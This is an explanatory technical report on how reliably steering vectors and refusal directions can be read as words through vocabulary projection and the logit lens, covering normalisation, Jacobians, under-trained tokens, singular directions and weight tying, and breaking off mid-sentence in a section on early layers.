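# How reliably can steering vectors and refusal directions be read as words? The effect of embedding-space geometry

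## What is a direction in a language model, and how is it turned into words?

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To make each prediction, the model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands of entries long. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to this internal state while the model runs. Different vectors can make its answers more cautious, make them sadder, or make it decline requests it would normally accept. The quickest way to guess what such a vector represents is to multiply it by the table the model uses to score output tokens and see which tokens score highest. How much those tokens reveal depends on what the multiplication does, which is easiest to see by following one token through the model.

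### From a token to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer starts with an embedding matrix, W_E, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each input token's vector becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In the largest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which much of this work began, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the residual stream has 1,600 dimensions and there are 48 layers.

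Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update in two steps, leaving out the normalisation inside the layer:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this. Each layer's contribution stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

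After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain and adds a learned constant. The simpler RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and applies the gains. The model then scores each token in the vocabulary using the unembedding matrix, W_U, which also holds one vector per token. It multiplies the token's vector by the normalised residual stream, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results to get the token's raw score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged.

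Elhage and colleagues explain why W_U shouldn't undo W_E, using a hypothetical transformer with no layers, whose output is W_U W_E applied to the current token. The best such a model can do is predict the next token from the current one, so it should give "Obama" a high score after "Barack". If W_U undid W_E, the model would return "Barack" instead. Some models, including GPT-2, nevertheless use the same matrix for both W_E and W_U (weight tying).

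### Directions and steering vectors

The multiply-and-add operation that produces a logit is called the dot product. It grows when two vectors point the same way and when either gets longer. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths, leaving a number from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). A direction is what remains of a vector if one ignores its length. Much interpretability research assumes that models represent concepts as directions, so that the dot product of an activation (the residual stream's value at some layer and position) with a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

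A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to the residual stream to shift the model's behaviour. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, write this as

h_steered = h + α v̂

where h is the activation, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one and α is the strength. They set α as a fraction of the length of the activation it modifies, so that long and short activations get a proportionate push.

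The usual recipe for v is difference-in-means. Run the model on one set of prompts that show the wanted behaviour and on a contrasting set that doesn't, record the activations at some layer, and subtract:

v = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

The refusal direction is a direction in the residual stream along which a model's tendency to decline a request varies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) using difference-in-means. They subtracted the model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones, at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction.

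The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common and keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. Xenos and colleagues tested how much this matters by building a dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic cluster. The vector they obtained by subtracting the average of all class means had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so it mostly represented the topic. Its score on a steering benchmark was 46% lower than with balanced data.

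Careful researchers therefore take further steps beyond a single subtraction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed emotion vectors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and then removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text. They still expected some confounds to remain.

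### The logit lens, and three operations that look alike

The word-reading trick comes from a blog post. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, noticed that vectors in GPT-2 make sense as words at the very start and at the very end of the model, and asked what would happen if one applied the output step to the layers in between. In its common form the logit lens is

logits = W_U · norm(h)

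with h an intermediate activation and norm the final normalisation. The results were often sensible guesses. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer's top continuation was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". Very early layers often gave nonsense. The post is modest about the method, describing it as one way of getting some of the information out.

Researchers handle normalisation differently, and this alone can produce different word lists for the same vector. nostalgebraist normalised the activations but left out the learned gains. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as multiplication by W_U with no normalisation. Xenos and colleagues apply the full final normalisation, even to steering vectors.

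Nostalgebraist read activations as words. An activation is a state the model was actually in while processing a particular text, and the resulting list of words approximates what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. We can check this list against what the model outputs.

Reading a direction as words uses the same arithmetic as the logit lens, but with a steering vector in place of the activation. A steering vector is a difference between averages, and the model is never in that state on any text. The resulting list therefore ranks tokens by how well their output vectors line up with the direction, and isn't a prediction of anything. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) distinguishes the two uses by applying the logit lens to activations and separately projecting function vectors (steering vectors that make a model carry out a task such as giving antonyms) to see what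 they push towards. In this report, "vocabulary projection" means reading a direction in this way.

To write instead of read, one looks up a token's vector and adds it to the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Claude models, treats reading and writing as separate uses of its token vectors, which it corrects for the effect of later layers. The choice of vector matters because, in a model without weight tying, a token has one vector in W_E and a different one in W_U. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains extra input tokens for behaviours such as answering in French, starting each from the average word embedding of its instruction. The ordinary token closest to the trained French token is "French", at a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52. This is unsurprising given the starting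 point, and because it compares only input embeddings, it doesn't show which words W_U would produce from the same vector.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a model has three dimensions and four tokens: "careful", "reckless", "piano" and "the". Each of two pairs of prompts describes one situation, handled carefully in one prompt and recklessly in the other. The careful prompts give the activations (3, 1, 4) and (1, 2, 6), and the reckless ones give (−1, 0, 4) and (−1, 1, 4). The means are (2, 1.5, 5) and (−1, 0.5, 4), and their difference, (3, 1, 1), is the steering vector. If we ignore normalisation for now, the dot products are as follows.

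| Token | Vector in W_U | Score of the activation (3, 1, 4) | Score of the steering vector (3, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | (2, 0, 1) | 10 | 7 |
| piano | (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| the | (0, 0, 3) | 12 | 3 |
| reckless | (−2, 0, 1) | −2 | −5 |

All four prompts' activations read as "the", because they all have a large third coordinate and "the" points along it. Subtraction removes most of that shared part, so the steering vector's list has "careful" at the top and "reckless" at the bottom, as hoped.

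Real lists contain many unrelated words like "piano", which ranks second here. Two of its five points come from the second coordinate, where the careful prompts happened to have higher values, perhaps because one of them mentioned music. The other three come from the first coordinate, which separates careful from reckless. "Piano" gets those three points because its vector happens to point partly in the careful direction, not because of anything in the prompts.

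Small changes to the token vectors can change the order of the list. If the vector for "the" is stretched to (0, 0, 8), its score rises to 8 and passes that of "careful", although its cosine similarity with the steering vector stays at 0.30, against 0.94 for "careful". Normalisation can also change the order. RMSNorm with equal gains does not, because it divides every score by the same number. But if the learned gain on the second coordinate is three times the gain on the others, the steering vector is in effect (3, 3, 1), and "piano" ranks first by 9 to 7.

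To write "careful" into the reckless activation (−1, 0, 4), we can add (4, 0, 2), which is twice the output vector of "careful". This raises the logit of "careful" from 2 to 12. It also raises the logit of "the" by 6 and that of "piano" by 4, and lowers that of "reckless" by 6. Token vectors overlap, so we can't change one word's logit this way without changing others.

### Why people read directions this way, and how the reading can fail

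Reading a direction this way takes one matrix multiplication. Zhang and colleagues point out that it needs no labelled data or trained classifier, and in good cases the direction's meaning seems obvious from the output. The "desperate" vector of Sofroniew and colleagues raises the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt"; their "sad" vector raises those of "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The lowest-scoring tokens can be informative too. *SV-Detect* (2026), which uses steering vectors to tell machine-written text from human text, treats the top tokens as machine-leaning and the bottom tokens as human-leaning. Its bottom tokens include "itially" and "£", and it advises reading only the consensus of several layers because any single layer is noisy.

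Other lists are harder to interpret. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to prefer safe options and found that the fine-tuning amounted to adding nearly the same vector everywhere. The top ten tokens for that vector include "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet". The same procedure on a model that had learned facts about Tokyo under a code name gave "teger", "URI" and "engender". Ranking tokens always produces a top ten, even when no token stands out, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores that the Tokyo list is less meaningful. The best token scored 0.08 on the safety list and 0.072 on the Tokyo list, and the scores in the safety top ten span only about 0.01.

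A list of words that doesn't fit the concept can still be an accurate reading of a vector that captures the concept poorly. Xenos and colleagues found that the difference-in-means vector for date-related programming in Qwen3-8B gave "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". Their own method, which filters out variation shared with other concepts, gave date-handling code such as ".strftime". The first list was probably poor because the subtraction left unrelated variation in the vector. A list can also be poor because no single token in the vocabulary expresses the concept.

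The more basic risk is that the direction and W_U don't share a coordinate system. nostalgebraist observed that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same thing, and the logit lens would then return gibberish. Residual connections make this less likely, because each layer adds to the old vector and doesn't have to replace it, but they don't rule it out. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT Neo. *SV-Detect* drew its word lists from a GPT-Neo model, so those lists warrant some caution. Even where the lens works on late layers, it gets worse towards the early ones, though some other lenses correct for this.

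A word list also doesn't show what happens when the vector is in use. Xenos and colleagues state that their lists don't measure changes in token probabilities during generation. Measuring those changes requires running the model twice, with and without the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does this and compares the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of the unwanted one in each run, which includes the effect of all the later layers.

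The remaining factor is the shape of the vector space, which can move words up or down a list for reasons unrelated to the concept. The three possible causes are shared input and output embeddings, anisotropy, and a few dimensions with very large values.

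## What exactly does projecting a direction onto the vocabulary measure?

Vocabulary projection would be an imperfect guide to a steering vector even in a model with none of those three features. It shows how the vector would change the logits if it reached the unembedding unaltered and the final normalisation only multiplied everything by a constant. Real models violate both conditions, and we can calculate by how much.

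### Adding a direction at the last layer

Suppose someone adds a direction d, at strength α, to the residual stream h after the last layer. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so the logits change by

Δlogits = W_U · norm(h + αd) − W_U · norm(h)

Vocabulary projection replaces this with W_U · d. To see when that is fair, take RMSNorm with all gains equal to one. It divides h by its root mean square, r, which is proportional to the length of h. If r stayed the same after the addition, the terms in h would cancel and leave

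Δlogits = (α / r) · W_U · d

This ranks the tokens exactly as W_U · d does, because α / r is a single positive number. But adding d usually changes the length of the vector, and so changes r. For small α, the correct formula is

Δlogits ≈ (α / r) · W_U · (d − d_h)

where d_h is the part of d that lies along h. Normalisation cancels this part because stretching h without turning it leaves norm(h) unchanged. W_U · d therefore gives the right ranking when d is nearly at right angles to h and short compared with it. A smaller α doesn't help if d leans towards h, because the cancelled part shrinks in proportion to the rest. LayerNorm also subtracts the average coordinate, so it removes any part of d that is the same in every coordinate.

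For example, suppose h = (10, 0, 0) and d = (2, 1, 0). Token A's output vector is (1, 0, 0) and token B's is (0, 1, 0), and the normalisation rescales vectors to length one. Before d is added, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Adding d gives (12, 1, 0), whose length is about 12.04, so A now scores 0.997 and B scores 0.083.

| Calculation | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, W_U · d | 2 | 1 |
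| Projection divided by the original length of h | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, without the part of d along h | 0 | 0.1 |
| Actual change | −0.003 | 0.083 |

Projecting d onto the vocabulary ranks A first, but adding d to h slightly lowers A's score and raises B's. The 2 in d's first coordinate only lengthens h. A's score falls slightly because adding d also turns the vector towards B and away from A.

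This error can be large in real models. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured it for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They projected each head's output with the normalisation's scale frozen, then compared the result with the change in logits when they removed that output and recomputed the normalisation. For the correct next token, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. In a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero, as the derivation predicts. They measured only the correct token's logit, so the 49% doesn't show how much a top-ten list would change.

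Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses a looser approximation, C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d), where C is the final normalisation followed by W_U. At best, this ranks the tokens correctly. It can't get the sizes right, because the effect of adding d depends on its length, which normalisation removes, so C(d) = C(100d). In the example above, the approximation predicts scores of 1.89 and 0.45 instead of 0.997 and 0.083.

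### Adding a direction at an earlier layer

Researchers often steer at a middle layer, with many layers still to run. Let F stand for everything those later layers compute, so that F(h) is the final residual stream. The total change is then

Δlogits = W_U · norm(F(h + αd)) − W_U · norm(F(h))

For small α, F(h + αd) is approximately F(h) + αJd. Here J is the Jacobian of the later layers, a matrix of the rates at which each coordinate of the final residual stream responds to each coordinate of h. Because a layer adds its output to the stream, the Jacobian of one layer is I + A, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and A describes how the layer's own output responds. Two layers in a row give

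J = (I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

Any number of layers gives I + M, where M collects all the terms other than I, so

Jd = d + Md

The first term is the vector itself, carried to the end by the residual stream. Its contribution to the logits is the direct effect, which at any strength is W_U · norm(F(h) + αd) − W_U · norm(F(h)). The indirect effect is the rest of the total change, and comes from what the later layers do in response to d. Vocabulary projection estimates only the direct effect. (Baroni and colleagues define the direct effect in the same way, but some researchers also hold the normalisation's scale fixed and count its changes as indirect.)

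The two effects can differ completely. If a later layer erases the vector, so that Md = −d, the vector has no effect on the output but its word list stays the same. If later layers respond to d by writing a different vector, the words that become more likely may not be on the list.

The derivation so far follows a single token position, but people often add a steering vector at many positions, including prompt positions. A vector added at an earlier position can affect the current prediction only indirectly, through attention.

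Billa's measurements suggest that the later layers matter a good deal. At each layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, Billa added random vectors 1% as long as the activation and recorded how far the logits moved per unit of added length. On arithmetic prompts, the figure was 1,038 at layer 18, 415 at layer 24 and 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer. If only the direct effect counted, the figure would be about the same at every layer. The measurements don't show which tokens the later layers favour. Finding that out requires J itself, and the Jacobian lens uses an average of J over many texts.

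### Softmax and the learned gains

The scores can mislead even about a direction's direct effect. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, and the scores in a projection often share a large constant because token vectors have a lot in common. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity between a token's output vector and the mean output vector is 0.518. A direction that points along this mean gives most tokens a high score, but much of that score has no effect on the probabilities.

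The remedy is to subtract the mean row of W_U, written w̄, from each token's row w_t:

score of token t = (w_t − w̄) · d

Subtracting the mean token embedding from each token's embedding shifts every dot product with the direction by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The new values show how far each token's dot product is above or below the average. The subtraction can change the ranking by cosine similarity.

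For probabilities, the relevant average is a weighted one. It follows from the formulas in Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, that a small step d after the normalisation changes the log-probability of token t by about

d · (w_t − Σ p_s w_s)

where the sum weights each token's vector by its current probability, p_s. A step that doubles the probability of a one-in-a-billion token may put that token at the top of the list, but the model will still almost never produce it. Tokens unrelated to the concept can also gain. Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs such as "maintain" towards third-person forms such as "maintains", by adding a direction that separates the two. At intermediate strengths, a substantial share of the probability went to "to".

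A second source of error is leaving out the final normalisation's learned gains, which can reorder the list, as happened with "piano" in the earlier example. Multiplying each column of W_U by its gain before projecting fixes this, and is mathematically equivalent to applying the gains in the normalisation. Cancedda (2024) uses this method for Meta's Llama 2 models in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*.

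LayerNorm's learned constant, which RMSNorm lacks, should by contrast be left out. It adds the same amount to a token's logit on every input, so it cancels when one subtracts the unsteered logits from the steered ones. But passing the steering vector itself through the full LayerNorm adds the constant's contribution to the token scores, even though it isn't part of the vector. Yamagiwa and colleagues use this contribution as a rough measure of how readily GPT-2 Small produces each token in general, so a word list that includes it favours common tokens whatever the vector.

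### Long rows and junk tokens

A dot product also depends on length. If d is a random unit vector in n dimensions, the magnitude of a token's score is typically about the length of its row divided by √n. Doubling a row's length doubles its scores, whether positive or negative, so tokens with long rows tend to appear at the top or bottom of the lists for many directions.

Yamagiwa and colleagues found a closely related bias in GPT-2 Small. For each of the model's 144 attention heads, they projected every token's row onto the directions that the head reads from or writes to. The rank correlation between the length of this projection and the length of the original row averaged 0.73. When they subtracted the mean row and then scaled every row to length one, the average fell to −0.15. The order of the two steps matters. When they rescaled without subtracting the mean, the relationship between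 a token's vector and how readily the model produces it almost disappeared.

The model computes logits with the full rows, however, so the logit of a token with a long row does change more. This makes the unscaled rows better for predicting which logits will move. A reader who wants to name a concept usually needs the rescaled rows, which are better for finding the tokens whose rows point most nearly the same way as d.

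Rescaling can also make very short rows look important. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) found 485 near-zero rows that all point in the same direction in the input embeddings of GLM-4.7, a 358-billion-parameter model. If an unembedding matrix had rows like these, rescaling would make the scores of hundreds of tokens rise and fall together.

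Many odd words in these lists are probably under-trained tokens. Developers usually choose the vocabulary before training the model, often from different text, so some tokens hardly ever appear in the training data. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that because such a token is almost never the right answer, each training step pushes its output vector away from the model's average output. All the under-trained tokens get nearly the same push, so their vectors end up sharing a direction, which allows the model to give them all very low scores at once.

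A steering vector with even a small component along that direction raises the scores of all these tokens together. Land and Bartolo estimate that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, that would be 256 to 2,560 tokens, more than enough to fill a top-ten list. In GPT-2, the under-trained tokens include fragments of usernames, such as "TheNitrome" and "RandomRedditor".

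One can filter out undertrained tokens by averaging the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and dropping any token whose vector has a high cosine similarity with that average. For models whose input embeddings are separate from their output embeddings, Land and Bartolo instead look for unusually short input vectors. They checked their indicators on the open model OLMo v1.7 by prompting it to repeat each of 49,575 tokens. The model gave 191 of them a probability below 1%, and 175 of those were among the 2% that the indicators had ranked as most suspect. If a vocabulary has no unused tokens, developers can add some before training, as in *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenizers.

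### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

W_U is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the residual stream, each with a singular value σ. A step of length one along vᵢ changes the list of logits by a vector of length σᵢ. For any direction d,

‖W_U · d‖² = Σ σᵢ² (vᵢ · d)²

Directions with large singular values therefore have an outsized influence on word lists. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) found that the largest singular value was 3.8 times the second in Gemma-2-2B, 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.9 times in GPT-OSS-120B. Miyashita didn't subtract the mean row first, so part of the largest value may reflect a shift that softmax ignores.

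In Gemma, the top tokens for the leading direction are old spellings with the long s (ſ), such as "Houſe". This seems more likely to be because these tokens were too rare in the training data than because, as Miyashita concludes, Google trained the model on a large amount of text from before the nineteenth century. Land and Bartolo had found many long-s tokens among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models. Under-trained tokens should also share a direction, and the vectors of the top 20 tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Either way, a steering vector with a modest component along this direction could have archaic spellings at one end of its list.

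At the other extreme, some directions hardly affect the logits. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", and shows that Llama 2 13B depends on them. An early layer writes a large, almost entirely dark vector at the first token. Attention heads that aren't useful for a prediction then attend to that token, which keeps them from disturbing the prediction. When Cancedda removed a quarter of all the directions after layer 12 but kept the dark ones, the model's average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Removing the dark directions in the early layers did much more damage. So a direction can matter a great deal to later layers even if it has almost no effect on a word list.

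Dark directions can also affect the logits through the final normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop close to zero after about the 755th of 768. Some neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively to the remaining directions. Their output makes the residual stream longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and shrinks the differences between logits. The model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token. The paper reports such neurons in several model families, including Llama 2.

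One can check a steering vector for this problem by dividing the length of its component in the dark directions by its total length, as Stolfo and colleagues do for neurons. With 12 dark directions out of 768, a random vector would score about 0.125. A vector that scores far higher has little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and its word list mostly reflects the small part outside the dark directions.

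### Why even a random vector gets a top ten

If the token vectors pointed in independent random directions in n dimensions, their cosine similarities with any given direction would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For the largest GPT-2, which has 1,600 dimensions, that is 0.025. But with 50,257 tokens, the best match would reach about 0.11 and the tenth about 0.09. Chance alone would therefore produce a top ten with closely spaced scores, like the safety list from Gemma 3 12B. The evidence in that list's favour is that many of its words have related meanings.

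A large vocabulary also gives a reader many chances to see a pattern, and the intended word may rank far down the list. Billa built a steering vector to make a model answer "odd" in a parity task. In the vector's projection, "odd" ranked 13,440th, and adding the vector raised the token's probability by only 0.003.

The random-direction control guards against reading too much into such a list. It tests whether d's top scores are higher than those of many random vectors of the same length, projected with exactly the same corrections. Comparing the spread of scores across the vocabulary also helps, since a low spread means that d mostly adds the same amount to every logit or lies in directions that W_U maps close to zero. Whether the words form a theme is a matter of judgement, so the judge should see the real list mixed with random ones, without knowing which is which.

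Researchers use similar baselines elsewhere. Cancedda compares the effect of removing dark directions with that of removing random ones. Even unrelated matrices have some similarity, so Yamagiwa and colleagues subtract the average similarity of 64 pairs of random matrices from their similarity scores for attention heads.

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors is a weak test, because real activations don't spread evenly over all directions. Any difference between two groups of activations may align with W_U better than a random vector does. A stricter control is to shuffle the prompts between the two sets and recompute the difference in means. If the shuffled vectors give word lists as striking as the original's, the words probably come from the model or the prompts in general, not from the concept.

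## What changes when a model uses one matrix for both input and output words?

Every word list so far has ranked tokens by their output vectors, the rows of W_U. In a model with weight tying, these rows are also the tokens' input vectors. A word can then appear on a steering vector's list because the vector makes the word more likely or because it resembles the word's input vector. Many of the models that interpretability researchers use most, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, have tied weights.

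### Where weight tying came from, and which models use it

Two groups working with recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, independently argued for weight tying in 2016. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) tied the matrices of a model, which cut it from 66 million parameters to 51 million. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 78.4 to 74.3 on unseen text.

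Ordinary training treats the word that came next as right and every other word as wrong. In *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016) added a term that gives partial credit to words whose input vectors resemble that of the right word. They argued that, under idealised conditions, this term pushes the output matrix into the same space as the input matrix, so a model might as well use one matrix for both. In a small test, the distance between the two spaces (0 if identical, 1 if at right angles) fell to about 0.06 when they trained on the new term alone, but was almost 1 with the ordinary objective alone. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect separate matrices to become alike under ordinary training.

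Tying saves proportionally much more memory in small models than in large ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for Pythia, a family of open models with separate matrices. Tying would remove 37% of the parameters at the smallest size, 70 million, but under 5% at 2.8 billion. Many developers therefore tie only their smaller models. The table below combines that paper's account with the lists in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) and *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026).

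| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B, 14B, 32B |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 2.4B | 7.8B |
| Llama 3 | 3.2 1B | 3.1 8B |
| SmolLM2 | 135M, 360M, 1.7B | – |
| OLMo | first 1B release | later 1B release, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Pythia | – | all sizes, 70M to 12B |

The newer Qwen3.5 also seems to tie the two matrices only in its smaller models. Qwen's model card marks the output matrix of the 4B version as tied, and the card for the 9B version has no such note. But size isn't a reliable guide, since IBM's Granite 3.1 ties them at 8B. It is worth checking whether a model is tied before interpreting its word lists, including those from Qwen3-1.7B, a tied model used in later work on refusal.

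### The shared matrix ends up looking like an output matrix

Press and Wolf worked out how training changes each kind of row. Suppose the final vector is h and the model gives token k probability p_k. In an untied model, one training step changes the output rows by

row of the correct next token: + η (1 − p) h

row of every other token k: − η p_k h

where η is the size of the step. Every output row moves at every step, but an input row moves only when its token appears in the text. A tied row gets both kinds of update, and most of them are of the output kind. Press and Wolf therefore expected a tied matrix to resemble an output matrix. They checked by asking whether two matrices agree on which pairs of words are similar. In their large model the rank correlation was 0.77 between the tied and output matrices, 0.45 between tied and input, and 0.16 between input and output.

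Lopardo and colleagues asked whether the same holds for transformers, using three pairs of models. OLMo-1B (tied) and OLMo-1B-0724 (untied) share an architecture but were trained on different versions of a dataset. GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied) were trained on the same data but differ somewhat in design. Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied) differ in size and perhaps in data.

Separately trained models can store the same information in different coordinates, so comparing their vectors directly reveals little. For the first two pairs, Lopardo and colleagues therefore scored each comparison with no adjustment, after the best rotation, and after the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same token.

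| Comparison | No adjustment | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo: untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| OLMo: untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Pythia output and GPT-Neo | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia input and GPT-Neo | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Pythia input and Pythia output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

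After either kind of alignment, the tied matrix is closer to the output matrix. The Qwen3 models have different numbers of dimensions, so for them the researchers compared each token's ten nearest neighbours. The tied matrix shared 71% of its neighbours with the output matrix and 37% with the input matrix. The gap was smaller for GPT-Neo and Pythia, at 41% with the output matrix and 37% with the input matrix. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) also reports that similarities between tokens in tied matrices follow the pattern of output matrices.

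The differences in data and size matter less when comparing the two untied OLMo matrices with each other, because both come from the same training run. A change of dataset should lower both of their scores against the tied model, but it doesn't readily explain why one is lower than the other.

Leftover randomness from initialization is a bigger worry. After 20,000 training steps, the untied OLMo input rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output rows. Rows that have changed so little would align poorly with any matrix from another run, perhaps even another untied input matrix. Comparing the input matrices of two untied runs would show how much this matters, but Lopardo and colleagues don't report this. The linear scores also have a floor above zero, since the best linear map between two random matrices with about 50,000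 tokens and 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.2.

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to gradients, which determine how training changes each number in the matrix. When they trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70% of the matrix's gradient over the first 1,000 steps came from its output role. They then multiplied the input gradients by five and trained for 10,000 steps. Similarity to the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369.

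Those shifts are in the predicted direction, but they are tiny and come from one run per setting. If the 70:30 split had held, the intervention would have raised the input share to about two thirds, but the matrix stayed much closer to the output side. The relative size of the gradients is probably only part of the explanation. Another part may be that output updates reach every row at every step, as Press and Wolf pointed out.

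### Token frequency and row length

These updates also affect each row's length, which matters because long rows get extreme scores for many directions. Lopardo and colleagues plotted row length against token frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps. Nearly all the untied input rows had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to where they began. The tied rows looked much like the untied output rows. In both, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell for the most common tokens.

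If the pattern lasts through training, a dot-product list from W_U or a tied matrix will tend to have fairly common tokens at its top and bottom. A list from an untied W_E should have less of this bias. But rare tokens' input rows stay close to their random starting values, so some will match a direction by chance.

Rare tokens also tend to fill the list of top tokens when a lens fails. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens's top tokens at early layers mostly fall outside the 1,000 most frequent. The paper suggests this is likely because there are tens of thousands of these rarer tokens, so a lens that can't decode a layer will usually pick one of them. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, gives mostly frequent tokens at the same layers.

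### One word list or two

In an untied model, a direction d has a second word list besides the usual one from W_U · d. The second list, from W_E · d, ranks tokens by how well their input vectors line up with d.

When a model uses separate input and output matrices, the lists of words closest to a direction in each matrix should usually differ. In the untied OLMo and Pythia models, the raw cosine similarity between a token's input and output vectors averages 0.012 and −0.001, respectively, and Guha found that the two are largely at right angles in several other untied models. These vectors can be compared without alignment because both matrices belong to the same model and use the same residual stream. So a direction that exactly matches the input vector for "careful" would, on average, have almost no direct effect on the logit of "careful".

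The input-side list can still be useful. The linear map raises the similarity between the untied OLMo's two matrices to 0.574, so they contain related information in different coordinates. Early layers are trained to process input vectors, so W_E · d may indicate how d will affect them. W_U · d is the better guide for a vector added near the end of the model.

In a tied model, the W_E and W_U lists are the same, except that the final normalisation's gains apply only on the output side. Vocabulary projection still measures the direct effect as accurately as in an untied model, because the model computes its logits with the shared matrix. But if "piano" tops the list, the direction may come from prompts that contained "piano" rather than from anything that leads the model to produce the word. An untied model allows a partial check, because a trace of the input word should appear on the W_E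 list but not on the W_U list.

Some words on a list may repeat the same evidence, whether or not the model ties its matrices. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of words in the input matrices of six models, some tied and some untied. Most neighbours were the same word with different capitalization, spacing or punctuation. In DeepSeek-V3, which is untied, the five nearest neighbours of "run" were all such variants, and "running" and "ran" were not among them. If "run", "Run" and ".run" all appear near the top of an input-side list, they should count as one match.

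### Why an early layer can echo the prompt

Before the first layer, the residual stream holds the input token's embedding (GPT-2 also adds a vector for its position). In a tied model, ignoring normalisation, the logit lens then scores token s by the dot product of its row w_s with the input token's row w_t. The input token's own score is the squared length of its row. Another token beats it only if

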